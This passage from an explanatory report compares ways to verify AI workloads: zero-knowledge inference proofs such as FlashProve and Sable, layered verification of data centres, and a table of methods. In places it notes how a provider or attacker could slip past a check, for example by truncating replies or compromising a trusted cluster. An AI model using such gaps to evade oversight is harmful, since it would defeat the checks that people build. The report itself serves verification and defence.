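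These proofs became much faster in 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves results from Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, while FlashProve takes about 9 seconds.

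| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time | Slowdown factor | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 | 1,024 | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 72–94 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX Pro 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX Pro 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 41 | No |
| zkLLMPoT | 13B | One A100 | 512 | 131 s, added up from tests of separate parts | Not reported | Yes, by design |

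The Sable factors compare the proof with Solberg's own whole-number version of the model. The factor for 4,096 tokens is about 90 when the proof is compared with a faster standard server. A 1,000-second GPU job would take 1,100 seconds in confidential mode at 10% overhead, and at least 20 hours with FlashProve.

That rules out proving every reply of a busy service, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve could cover 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 1.3 hours on one H100. A service could also prove a random sample of its replies. Proving one in 1,000 at a slowdown factor of 94 would add about 9% to its GPU time. The formula for recomputation would also give the chance of catching a cheat this way.

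Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that each FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. The Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them.

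Another limitation of FlashProve is that, according to Solberg, a proof by default confirms only the single most likely next token after a stretch of text. This is enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser rule, but a provider could cut a reply short and still pass. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes work towards proofs of full replies, with an example using a much smaller model of 0.6 billion parameters.

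Sable covers the full reply, including where it stops and any random choices made in generating it. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them completely, so Sable best suits open models. A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, while recomputing the same work costs about 0.13 cents. Recomputing is normally the better choice for anyone who already has the weights and a trusted computer.

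The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests. An auditor should test the converted version and require the developer to serve it, since the proof does not cover the original.

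The audit example most closely matches *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the model's score. The developer cannot adjust the model to fit the questions, but it sees them because it has to run them. An auditor who wants to keep questions secret for another test still needs a TEE or a trusted cluster.

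Proving a whole training run is still impractical. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

A proof lets a verifier check that an answer is correct without trusting the operator or any chip maker. The verifier must still trust the cryptographers who designed the protocol and the programmers who wrote the checking software. Ansari rated the method as "requires R&D" in September, before FlashProve appeared. That rating now looks too pessimistic for short audits of a model like Maverick, though still fair for everyday use.

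### Why Baker and colleagues want several layers

None of these methods checks everything, and anyone trying to cheat will target whatever is checked least well. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, confirming that they meet the rules, accounting for all computing at known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres.

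They therefore propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer would include a way to carry out all four tasks. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). Gomes makes a similar argument about open models: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability each leave some threats uncovered.

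The main objection is that every layer adds cost, delay and more parties to trust. More checks also mean more false alarms. If three layers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. The layers may also share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors would both probably rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so an attacker who compromised a cluster could undermine both.

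The objection is strong for a bank or an ordinary safety audit, where one or two extra checks may be enough. It is weaker for a treaty between rivals, because both sides may reject evidence from each other's suppliers. Having too few tools also causes delay. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David, a blogger who says he is not an expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification would let them reopen.

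Researchers also disagree about which layers to build first. Some want to start by checking that data centres only run approved models, which is simpler than checking training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into these checks. They would support a complete pause on training, whereas checks on training could allow some of it to continue within agreed limits. Even the simpler checks need a way to account for undeclared computing, which neither recomputation nor a zero-knowledge proof provides.

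### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 | Whom the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations from two makers | A second server and a second run | Possible for processors, but not for NVIDIA's GPUs | NVIDIA, and both processor makers not to share a flaw |
| Open roots of trust | Little speed, but new chips | Designs exist, but leading AI chips have yet to adopt vetted ones widely | The maker, its factory and its certificate authority |
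| Dismantling sampled chips | About $30,000 per H100, plus laboratory work | Research | The laboratory and whoever selects the chips |
| Public software logs | Almost no speed, but continual review | In use at Apple and Meta | The chip maker, the log's keepers and the reviewers |
| Separate devices, including FlexHEG | New hardware and an unknown slowdown | Research, with strong versions several years away | The device's designers, factory and guards |
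| Recomputing a sample | Roughly the share recomputed, plus a trusted cluster | Feasible for inference, but unsolved problems for training | The cluster's hardware and guards |
| Power and network measurement | Sensors and analysis | Basic meters exist, but reliable analysis needs research | Whoever installs the sensors and estimates normal use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 41 to 94 times the normal computation for the work proved | Working prototypes for inference, impractical for whole training runs | The protocol's designers and the authors of the checking software |
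| Several layers together | The sum of the layers, plus more false alarms | Staff-based layers first, technical ones later | Several parties, though no single one if the layers are independent |
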